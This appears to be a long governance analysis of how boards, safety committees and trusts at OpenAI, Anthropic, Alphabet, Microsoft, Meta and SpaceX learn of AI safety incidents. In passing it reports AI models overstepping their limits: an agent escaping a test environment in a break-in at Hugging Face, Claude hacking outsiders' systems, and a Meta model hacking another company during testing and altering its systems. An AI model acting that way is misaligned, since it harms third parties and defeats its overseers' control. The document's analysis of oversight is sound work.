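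The only information that the newer framework clearly requires OpenAI to give the SSC is about material changes to the framework itself. OpenAI presents these changes to the committee "for oversight", which does not amount to asking for its approval. The committee therefore has no stated right to be told about incidents, although it does have a right to be told about material changes to OpenAI's procedure for handling them.

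For the EU, OpenAI's framework assigns the oversight role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in Europe, rather than to the Safety and Security Committee. The assurance about risk processes that the EU's code requires may therefore go to the Irish board and never reach the committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI could still send the same papers to both.

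| Source | What the SSC may demand or do | What management must provide without a request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorandum, clause 9 | Approve or refuse actions on safety and security | Presumably a description of each action that needs approval |
| Memorandum, clause 10 | Attend meetings of the business's board and its committees (chair only) | The board's regular information and anything else it gets about AI safety (chair only) |
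| Memorandum, clause 11 | Require safety measures, including a halt to a release | Nothing |
| Memorandum, clause 13 | Staff, models and services, through the charity | Nothing |
| Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Reports and information from management; a review of its decisions | "Visibility into processes" |
| Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Nothing new | Material changes to the framework |

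The two frameworks also differ in legal force. Not For Private Gain, which calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one, points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it fails to follow the newer one. The SSC's right to demand reports is in the older framework, but the newer one refers readers to that part for details about governance, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI has to honour that right. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, and management could dispute which reports the board's role requires.

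The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI planned to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 the text was 17 months old and was still written as if the company had a single board. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but no newer version seems to have appeared by early December. The company has since published more about its procedures, including a section on incident response in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), so its internal rules may be more current than the framework.

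In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that it should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It was still writing the rules for this. The SSC's existing reviews seem to come mostly before a release, so they can miss a research prototype like the one behind most of the July break-in. The new documents could help the committee a good deal if OpenAI shared them, because members could then ask questions while a model was still in training.

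### The delays Kolter described

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript. Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model too. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

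The requests for data reveal more than the two formal delays. They show that the committee conducts a final review before at least some releases, receives material for it, and sometimes finds that material inadequate. They also show that the committee doesn't need to threaten a veto to get information. Management has good reason to find a missing test result quickly when waiting for it could delay a launch.

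Kolter testified under oath, but he had a reason to make the committee look effective because OpenAI was a defendant. He didn't identify the models, the length of the delays or the missing data. His account would fit a two-day delay for a late spreadsheet as well as a two-month delay for a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

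Everything Kolter described happened in the lead-up to a release. His testimony is good evidence that the SSC hears about models that are about to launch, but little evidence of whether it hears about a failed experiment, a skipped check or an agent that escaped its test environment. He also testified two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, when the first known warnings in that case were only just appearing inside OpenAI.

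In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained.

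TechCrunch reported that month that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If so, the committee presumably agreed to the release and must have seen some account of the new safeguards. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. A committee chair may have good reasons to keep quiet during an investigation, but Kolter's silence leaves his May testimony as almost the only public account of the committee's work from an insider.

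### Staff, secrecy and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment is the most thorough outside review of the SSC. Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote it, and they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. They still rate OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony, and presume that it complies with the clauses on the approval right and the chair's access to meetings. They don't allege that anyone has refused the committee information.

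They want OpenAI to publish the 2024 resolution and the contract language that defines "safety and security", since outsiders can't otherwise tell which decisions need the committee's approval. They also ask whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI might reasonably withhold parts of a contract that describe its security measures, but publishing a two-year-old resolution on the committee's powers seems less likely to do harm.

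They also found no public evidence that the charity has any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. It has hired people to give away money, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its grants for AI resilience, but as of September it had no chief executive. This is weak evidence about the SSC, because charities announce the people who run grant programmes but seldom announce a committee's analyst. Still, OpenAI could refute the criticism with a short statement, and the group has been raising it since November 2025.

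If the committee really has no staff, that probably limits it more than any gap in its legal rights, because part-time directors who can demand logs still need somebody to read them. Two or three technical people reporting to Kolter could compare the incident records with what executives had told the committee. Clause 13 appears to let the charity ask for that kind of help, and the charity's board can overrule the business on whether the request is reasonable.

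Bret Taylor's testimony in the same trial added to the group's concern. When a lawyer asked whether the charity had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said that the business is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argues that this ignores the charity's duty to oversee safety. That seems a little harsh, since the lawyer asked about research, but Taylor chairs both boards and could naturally have mentioned the SSC in his answer.

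The committee also relies on the quality of the work done by the teams under it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains, so *OpenAI Report Card* goes beyond the evidence in listing the team as dissolved. If the team did lose people or authority, the reports that reach the SSC could become less informative even if everyone followed the reporting rules.

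The oldest of these complaints is that the two boards overlap. By the autumn of 2026, nine of the charity's eleven directors also sat on the business's board. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, an SSC member since its creation, holds equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. If the committee's other members from 2024 still serve, three of the five sit on both boards.

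The overlap helps information reach the committee, because a director of both companies hears what the business's board hears, can inspect its records and knows which executives to ask. A fully separate committee might be more independent but less well informed. The overlap is more worrying once bad news has arrived, because directors who are thinking about a stock market listing may be slower to ask a follow-up question that could delay a product. Clause 8 of the memorandum is meant to prevent this by requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. This is a good rule, but nobody can easily check what a director was thinking about. Directors on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties, and the business's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

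### Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for having a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The appointment appears to be the latest change to the SSC.

It is not entirely clear that the appointment satisfies California's clause 14, which, unlike Delaware's version, requires at least one "current" director, besides the SSC's chair, to serve only the charity. If "current" means a person who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI should have taken one of those directors off the business's board, and a newcomer doesn't count. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. Counting a newcomer also gives the state what it presumably wanted, another director who isn't on the business's board.

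Christiano's expertise probably matters more than the head count. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. He can notice what is missing from a technical report on escaped agents, which few company directors could do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Given these views, he will presumably ask about near-misses.

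He is still one part-time member of a committee. In his job at the US government's centre for AI standards, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. That avoids a conflict of interest, but it also means he shouldn't pass the government's test results to the SSC. He asks readers to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his appointment doesn't yet prove much by that standard.

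The committee faced an early test when three former employees wrote to it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July break-in. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They deny breaking the company's rules on sharing information, but they had an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well.

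Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss all three, the effect on their colleagues matters to the committee. Balesni says he had been discussing work on keeping AI systems monitorable with board members as well as executives. Directors can learn things from such conversations that no framework requires management to report, and employees who are unsure of the rules will have fewer of these conversations. The SSC could ask management why it dismissed the three, and could tell staff in writing that they may contact its members.

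### The annual mission report

Clause 17 of the memorandum requires the business to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards its mission. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so the first report seemed due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and searches up to early December also found none. OpenAI may have published it somewhere obscure or under another name. The clause sets no exact date, so the company could also argue it has until the end of the year.

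There is therefore no annual report yet to show how the SSC learned of the summer's incidents, and the first one may not explain it either, because Clause 17 does not mention the committee. OpenAI could arguably comply by reporting only on charitable grants, medical research and the number of people who use ChatGPT.

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover how OpenAI kept the SSC informed, what staff and money the company gives the committee, and each time the committee halted or delayed a model. Some of this would need care, since a full account of why the committee delayed a model might describe a weakness that attackers could use.

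## Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven-seat board supervises the executives, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the directors. The directors learn of incidents mainly from management, and the trustees learn of them from management or the directors.

The board and the trustees need to know about incidents for different reasons. A director who hears that an AI agent has escaped from a test can press for the test to stop. The trustees' main power is to replace directors, so they rarely need to hear within hours, but they need to know what the directors were told and how they responded. Without that information, they can't tell whether the board was careless or management failed to inform it.

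### The directors and their safety committee

One of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026 because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. According to loops, that left three directors from the trust's side (Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected). Under the certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

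The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the other three while the seat was empty. This limited their ability to act more than their access to information, since a single director can ask for records. If the board had split over whether to hire outside investigators after an incident, Dario Amodei might have had the deciding vote on an inquiry into his own company's tests.

The board has a safety and risk committee, which Boeing's board lacked before the 737 MAX crashes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Liddell as its members in October. Two people are easy to brief quickly, but both have careers outside AI and neither works at Anthropic, so they would have trouble noticing what a technical report leaves out. Narasimhan does come from the drug industry, which has strict reporting habits. American drug companies have 15 days to tell the regulator about a serious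 and unexpected side effect, even if they doubt that the drug caused it.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the pre-release process described in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. The Frontier Red Team analyses whether each new model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The committee "helps oversee" model safety and security, but that wording leaves unclear whether it sees the red team's findings before or after a launch.

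Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If management makes that decision, the directors depend on a separate rule to hear about it in time.

Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its directors. This exempts Anthropic from some of the exchange's requirements, including an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair, sits on that committee. The audit committee must still consist of independent directors. Nasdaq's rules therefore protect a way for independent directors to learn of financial problems, but they contain nothing similar for AI safety problems.

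### What the trust is entitled to hear

The trust's clearest right to information is advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, under the pre-listing certificate these included transferring a majority of the company's shares and transferring a capable model. Incidents are unplanned, so this right can hardly cover them.

The trust also advises the board and leadership on maximising AI's benefits and mitigating its risks, as Anthropic said when it appointed the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee in January 2026. Trustees can learn a lot this way, particularly if executives bring them hard problems early. But whoever asks for advice chooses the subject, so a trustee whom executives consult about a launch won't necessarily hear about a test that failed the month before.

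For three years outsiders could not check whether the trust agreement gave the trustees anything stronger. In early October 2026, loops complained about this, and Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus later that month. That criticism is now out of date, and anyone can look up what the agreement entitles trustees to know.

Sharma explains that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. KSL put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. If the shares in that group made up half of that value, a 10% stake would cost about $75 billion. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, raised the concern that stockholders could use their power to enforce the trust to attack it. The 10% threshold makes such an attack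 unlikely, but it also prevents nearly everyone who might want to help the trustees from suing.

The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement independently. If managers stopped briefing the trustees fully, the company and the founders would probably side with the managers. The trustees would then have to enforce the agreement themselves, and would first have to notice that they were being told less.

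### Reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks and what safeguards it applies. It has also contained the company's most specific rules about informing the board and the trust, and those rules have changed considerably.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust equally. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, had to send both a quarterly report noting any deficiencies and tell them sooner about any substantial failure. Anthropic also promised to share the results of its main safety tests promptly with both.

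The second version, from October 2024, was more detailed about breaches but required the officer to report them only to the board. The officer had to notify the directors promptly of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm, and update them regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. But if the chief executive and the officer decided to go ahead with a model after assessing its capabilities, they still had to share the decision and the report behind it with both the board and the trust before acting on it.

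The third version took effect in February 2026 and centers on Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. Sharma writes that the chief executive and the officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other companies' AI will pose anyway.

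| Version | What the board was to receive | What the trust was to receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Quarterly reports noting deficiencies, early word of substantial failures, and test results | The same |
| October 2024 | Prompt notice of dangerous breaches, regular updates on substantial ones, and decisions to proceed | Decisions to proceed, with the reports behind them |
| February 2026 | Risk Reports that need its approval | Risk Reports that need its approval |

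The table lists the main duties in each version. The 2026 rewrite was extensive, so the 2024 rules on what directors must be told about breaches may no longer apply.

The approval rule is a real gain for the trust because trustees who must approve a document have to see it first and can ask questions until they are satisfied. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can similarly hold up a release until it gets the data it wants. But somebody has to judge whether a report "relies heavily" on the argument about other companies. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, the people who want to proceed decide whether the trustees get a vote. Sharma likewise advises investors to ask who ensures that Anthropic obtains the approvals it needs.

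The third version also changed what overseers need to know. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, objects that it drops Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei may be right that a fixed rule would have stopped Anthropic while its competitors carried on. But to check a judgement, directors have to read the evidence and know enough to disagree, while under a fixed rule they could simply ask whether the model passed.

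Trustees can learn more about a risk by reading an outside review alongside the company's own report. Mowshowitz notes that METR, which also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

The first two officers responsible for reporting to the board, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders of Anthropic. A founder can probably raise a concern with the board faster than a mid-level compliance manager could, and has less reason to fear losing the job. But the board also needs candid reports about other founders' decisions, which a founder may be reluctant to give. This is partly why the anonymous channel for suspected breaches that Anthropic lists in its *Voluntary Commitments* is useful.

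The policy's legal force is uncertain. Calvin also criticises Anthropic for writing a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he says contains no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. If California's SB 53 holds Anthropic to that document rather than the policy, the company could fail to send the trustees a promised report without breaking the law.

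### Safety procedures that Anthropic missed

When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it said that a review of the first year had found several cases in which it had not met the policy's exact requirements. Staff had finished one set of safety tests three days late. The policy had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests. Anthropic also thought that standard techniques might have slightly improved the models' performance in some tests, so those tests may have understated what the models could do.

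The company judged that all of this posed minimal risk, and the details make that believable. It said it used the three extra days to improve the tests. It also deserves some credit for publishing process failures that nobody outside could have found. The point about performance matters more to a board than the delay, because directors who see only a test result cannot know that the model could have done better.

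The officer's quarterly reports had to note deficiencies, so both the board and the trust should have learned of the late tests from them. Confirming that they did would require seeing the reports. The 2024 rules, which Anthropic adopted alongside the admission, would have made such notice less certain. A three-day delay is hardly a "substantial" breach, so the officer could have left it out of the board's updates, and the trustees had no stated right to updates on breaches.

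A quarterly table could list each missed deadline in one line, which directors could read in a few seconds. It would be reasonable not to discuss each one separately, but several late tests in a row would suggest that the testing team had too little time or too few people.

### Claude's access to outside systems

In 2026 Anthropic also had to explain cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. The company wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin included the letter in his list of criticisms. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic later walked back the letter, and that Amodei agreed that this and two other items on the list "could have been handled better".

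The letter matters for oversight because companies often explain an incident in similar words to legislators and to their own directors. "Misconfiguration" suggests a setting that an engineer can quickly correct. A director who read that word in a board paper would probably ask only whether the engineer had corrected it. If the paper said that Claude had broken into a stranger's computer, the director would also ask why the model carried on after it got in.

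This is nearly the opposite of Nguyen and colleagues' objection to the word "misaligned" in OpenAI's case. Both objections are fair, because an incident like this usually needs both a gap in the environment and a model that will use it. A label that names only one of these will steer the board away from the other. The safest board paper would describe what the model did, what it could reach and who had approved the set-up, and leave the diagnosis until later.

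The dispute concerned what Anthropic told Congress, not what it told its directors and trustees. If they received the same explanation, they should also have received the correction. Anthropic could settle most of the question by disclosing the date it first briefed each body and whether it later revised the account.

The scaling policy might not have prompted a briefing. Its duties to report breaches, at least in the 2024 version, applied when Anthropic broke the policy. A model can hack a stranger's server during a test even when staff have completed every assessment the policy requires. That would be an incident but not a breach, so the officer's duty to notify the board would not clearly apply. A safety committee could close this gap by requiring a briefing after specified events, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system.

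### The trustees' commentary in the Public Benefit Report

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public purpose. Anthropic plans to report annually, to the public as well as its stockholders. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that the company has made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith."

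The report closes with about two pages of commentary from the LTBT. This gives the trustees a regular place to address the public, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not have. The commentary comes after Anthropic's assessment and appears in Anthropic's publication, so it is less independent than a statement the trustees issued themselves. Still, it would be awkward for the company to drop the commentary in a later year, and a sudden change of tone would be noticeable.

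Such a commentary is most useful as evidence when trustees describe what they received. A trustee could write "We are satisfied with the company's approach to safety" after reading every incident report or after seeing only a slide deck. If the trustees said that they had reviewed 12 incidents, learned of each within a week and asked for more data on three, readers could compare that with what the company had disclosed. Trustees could do this without revealing technical details that would help an attacker.

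Anthropic also chose the goals it measures itself against. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites experts who say the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. That leeway is hard to avoid because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. Counts of incidents and missed tests are much easier to agree on, and a company that reported them every year would have less room to make a bad year look good.

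### Whether the trustees can use what they are told

Critics have worried that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the two AI safety experts among the first trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left and nobody had replaced them. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. After reading the 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) still described the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

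The criticism is largely right about the trustees' careers, which have mostly been in health, security policy and economics. Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist who joined in October, is a partial exception. Kahn reports that Stubbs uses AI tools in his research every day and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. He should be able to read a technical report critically, even if he has not worked on AI safety. General experience also has some value. Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and saw how badly a supervisor needs early information from the institutions it supervises.

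The trustees' lack of time is harder to fix. At least two of the four trustees in office in late October were also running other organisations. If each trustee gave the company two days a month, the four together would work less than half the hours of one full-time employee. A small staff of their own could read incident records and tell them which briefings had left something out.

Kahn reports that Cuéllar left the trust in August, about seven months after joining, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Management gained someone who knows what trustees do and don't get to hear, but the move raises a question about trustees' independence. A trustee who hopes for an executive post has a reason not to press for documents that management would rather not send. A rule that trustees can't join the company for two years after leaving the trust would remove most of that incentive.

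Even well-informed trustees may be overruled. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with employees' support. Anthropic has created a special class of stock that lets employees vote on certain limited matters. If founders and employees opposed the trustees, the dispute would resemble the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors had not explained their evidence to the staff. The trustees would need information they could share with employees, as well as information that convinced the trustees themselves.

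Defenders of the arrangement reply that the trustees have considerable formal power. Executives may influence the trustees, but they cannot elect the four directors themselves, and a board majority that answers to people without shares is unusual in a company this large. This is a good answer to the claim that the trust is powerless, but not to the worry about information, because trustees with a secure right to dismiss directors may still not know when to use it.

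Amodei defends the company by pointing to its record of costly decisions, which, in Mowshowitz's summary, include strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to the model Mythos. These decisions are decent evidence that Anthropic's current executives will give up some revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because the trust exists partly for a time when the executives are no longer so willing. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust would depend less on their character if there were firmer rules about what trustees must see.

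### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and American securities law now gives its directors a stronger reason to question management. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the documents for a share offering. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but a director can escape liability by showing that he or she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

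Delaware's duty of oversight, by contrast, mostly protects directors who trust a credible executive. The prospectus states that the Frontier Red Team analyses models before each release. A careful director would have asked, before the offering, whether the company had ever released a model without this analysis. If it had, the company would have had to change the statement or explain the exception.

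This protection applies to what was true at the time of the offering, so the prospectus does not become false if staff later skip an analysis. Investors could sue over a later statement that repeated the claim, but they would generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

A listed company must also have procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to disclose. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised First American, a title insurer, for failing at this. The penalty was nearly $500,000, a trivial sum for the company. In 2019 a journalist had told First American that its website exposed customers' documents. The company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it on schedule, but nobody told the senior executives before they made their public statements.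 The case closely resembles what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when response leaders did not know what responders had already found.

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules require a company to describe in its annual report how its directors, or a committee of them, learn about cybersecurity risks. The company must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The rules are about harm to the company's own systems and data, so they could cover an agent that stole secrets from Anthropic's systems but would apply less clearly to one that broke into someone else's.

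Materiality is also a poor filter for safety. An event can alarm an AI researcher but barely matter to the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and most near-misses would be like this. Securities lawyers also tend to make disclosures blander. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, although Anthropic's leaders have been much blunter elsewhere. Directors who relied on public filings would get the mildest account of events.

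A stock market listing could narrow the group of people who hear about an incident early. News that might move the share price becomes inside information, which companies are usually advised to share with as few people as possible. The directors would still be told, but a cautious lawyer might suggest not telling the trustees, who are not directors, until the public announcement. The law doesn't require that delay, because a company may share inside information with people who have agreed to keep it confidential. Anthropic could have the trustees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, then brief them on incidents the same day as the board.

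## Boards of companies for which AI is one business among several

OpenAI and Anthropic do little except build and sell AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026) have other large businesses, such as advertising, office software and rocket launches. At these companies, news of an incident has to pass through more layers of management to reach the board. If a model escapes from a test at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, the laboratory's managers may have to tell Google's managers, who then tell Alphabet's, before a director hears about it.

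Adding two steps to the hypothetical four-step route, at the same 80% rate, would cut the share of serious events that reach the board from 41% to 26%. Directors also have to divide their time between AI safety and matters such as antitrust cases, data centres and quarterly earnings. An escaped model that would take up most of a board meeting at Anthropic could look like a minor technical problem at Alphabet, so a council of executives may be the highest body that discusses it. Large listed companies do have some advantages, including internal auditors, compliance staff and long practice in reporting to directors.

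### Alphabet's new risk committee

Alphabet's board used to follow AI through its audit and compliance committee. In a letter to shareholders, the board's chair said that regular reports from that committee and from senior management kept directors involved (Alphabet, 2024). In October 2025 the board set up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee. Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, chairs the committee, which has three independent members.

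Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter requires managers to give the committee any information it reasonably requests. The committee can investigate with full access to the company's records, facilities and employees, and can hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense. Managers responsible for risk and compliance may also contact the committee personally at any time, so a head of safety with that responsibility would not need the chief executive's permission to do so.

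The charter is much vaguer about what the committee must receive. Managers report to it "as necessary or appropriate", and it has to meet only four times a year. The charter covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks without mentioning AI or incidents, and it excludes any risk that another committee or the full board oversees directly.

That exception could matter, because an AI incident could fall to any of three groups of directors. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) assigns ultimate responsibility for AI risk to the whole board, and oversight of the reliability of operations and infrastructure to the audit committee. If an AI agent broke into another company from a Google data centre, managers could reasonably send the report to the audit committee, the risk committee or the full board, or could assume that somebody else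 had already sent it.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names three internal councils that may approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Two belong to DeepMind and one to Google, and none is a committee of Alphabet's board.

### Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Microsoft has assigned responsible AI to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which also handles subjects such as climate and human rights. The company's president and its chief technology officer lead a Responsible AI Council below that committee. Under the Frontier Governance Framework that Microsoft published in February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deploying a high-risk model.

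Microsoft has made a firmer promise about cybersecurity. After a US government review board criticised its security culture in 2024, the company announced that its directors would get quarterly updates on its security programme. A fixed schedule stops managers from skipping a quarter because they think nothing is worth reporting, though they still choose what goes into each update. Equivalent updates on AI would also have to cover OpenAI's models, because Microsoft builds them into its products and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for a few months but gave up the seat in July 2024.

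At Meta, AI risk fits most naturally with the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee. Its remit has included the ways people could use Meta's services to cause harm, which covers a dangerous chatbot more clearly than a model that misbehaves in a test. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, "senior-level decision-makers", meaning executives, review risk assessments. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair of the board, and controls a majority of the votes that elect the other directors.

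Meta's board has a stronger arrangement for privacy. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent privacy committee, and an outside assessor must report directly to it every quarter. Meta accepted this under regulatory pressure after years of privacy scandals, but it shows that a very large company can run such a system.

It is less clear which SpaceX directors, if any, are responsible for AI safety. The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025, before SpaceX took it over, relies on individual "risk owners" for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Musk, who runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes, is its most powerful director, but the other directors depend on him to pass on what he learns. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so its directors are subject to Texas law rather than Delaware's duty of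 oversight.

### Shareholders' requests for AI oversight

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions for its annual meeting. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, shareholders requested board oversight of AI in Proposal 12. In two other proposals, they requested reports, one on misinformation created with AI and one on the data Alphabet uses to train and run its models.

Alphabet's board opposed all three proposals. In response to Proposal 12, it said that its committees already oversee the relevant risks and report to the full board, and that the directors' "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made prescriptive mandates unnecessary. The first point is reasonable, since the board had created a risk committee only months earlier. But that committee's charter doesn't mention AI, so shareholders can't tell what information about AI it receives.

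The point about expertise is true of the board as a whole, which includes Google's founders, a computer scientist who was formerly president of Stanford, and a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Any director may attend the risk committee's meetings, but none of these directors sits on it, and their expertise can only help them assess incidents they have been told about.

These proposals had almost no chance of passing because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about 52.7% of the votes and can defeat any proposal they both oppose. Their votes also make the overall result misleading. If every share voted and a proposal won 10% overall with both founders against it, it would have won about 21% of the other votes. A board that wanted to know what its outside investors thought would look at the result without the founders' votes.

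### Meta's hacking incident

On 5 August 2026 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error that gave the model access to the open internet. According to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta had worked on the tests with an outside firm, Irregular.

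An outside tester adds another layer of reporting below the board. The first person to notice that a model has reached the internet may work for the contractor, which has reasons to be careful about admitting a mistake. Meta's directors would then depend on the contract requiring the tester to report it, and on Meta's staff passing the report up. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

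Meta does not appear to have said when its directors learned of the incident or which committee handled it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge from Meta's first major test of this kind whether its board arrangements work, though this is not evidence that the directors found out late.

In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta questions that a director could also have asked, including whether removing or reducing the model's usual safeguards encouraged the behaviour and whether the model could have reached critical infrastructure. To answer the second question, Meta would have to work out what the model could have done as well as what it did, and a board needs the same information to judge a near-miss.

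### Cruise and General Motors

The most detailed public record of an AI incident inside a subsidiary concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company then about 80% owned by General Motors (GM). On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

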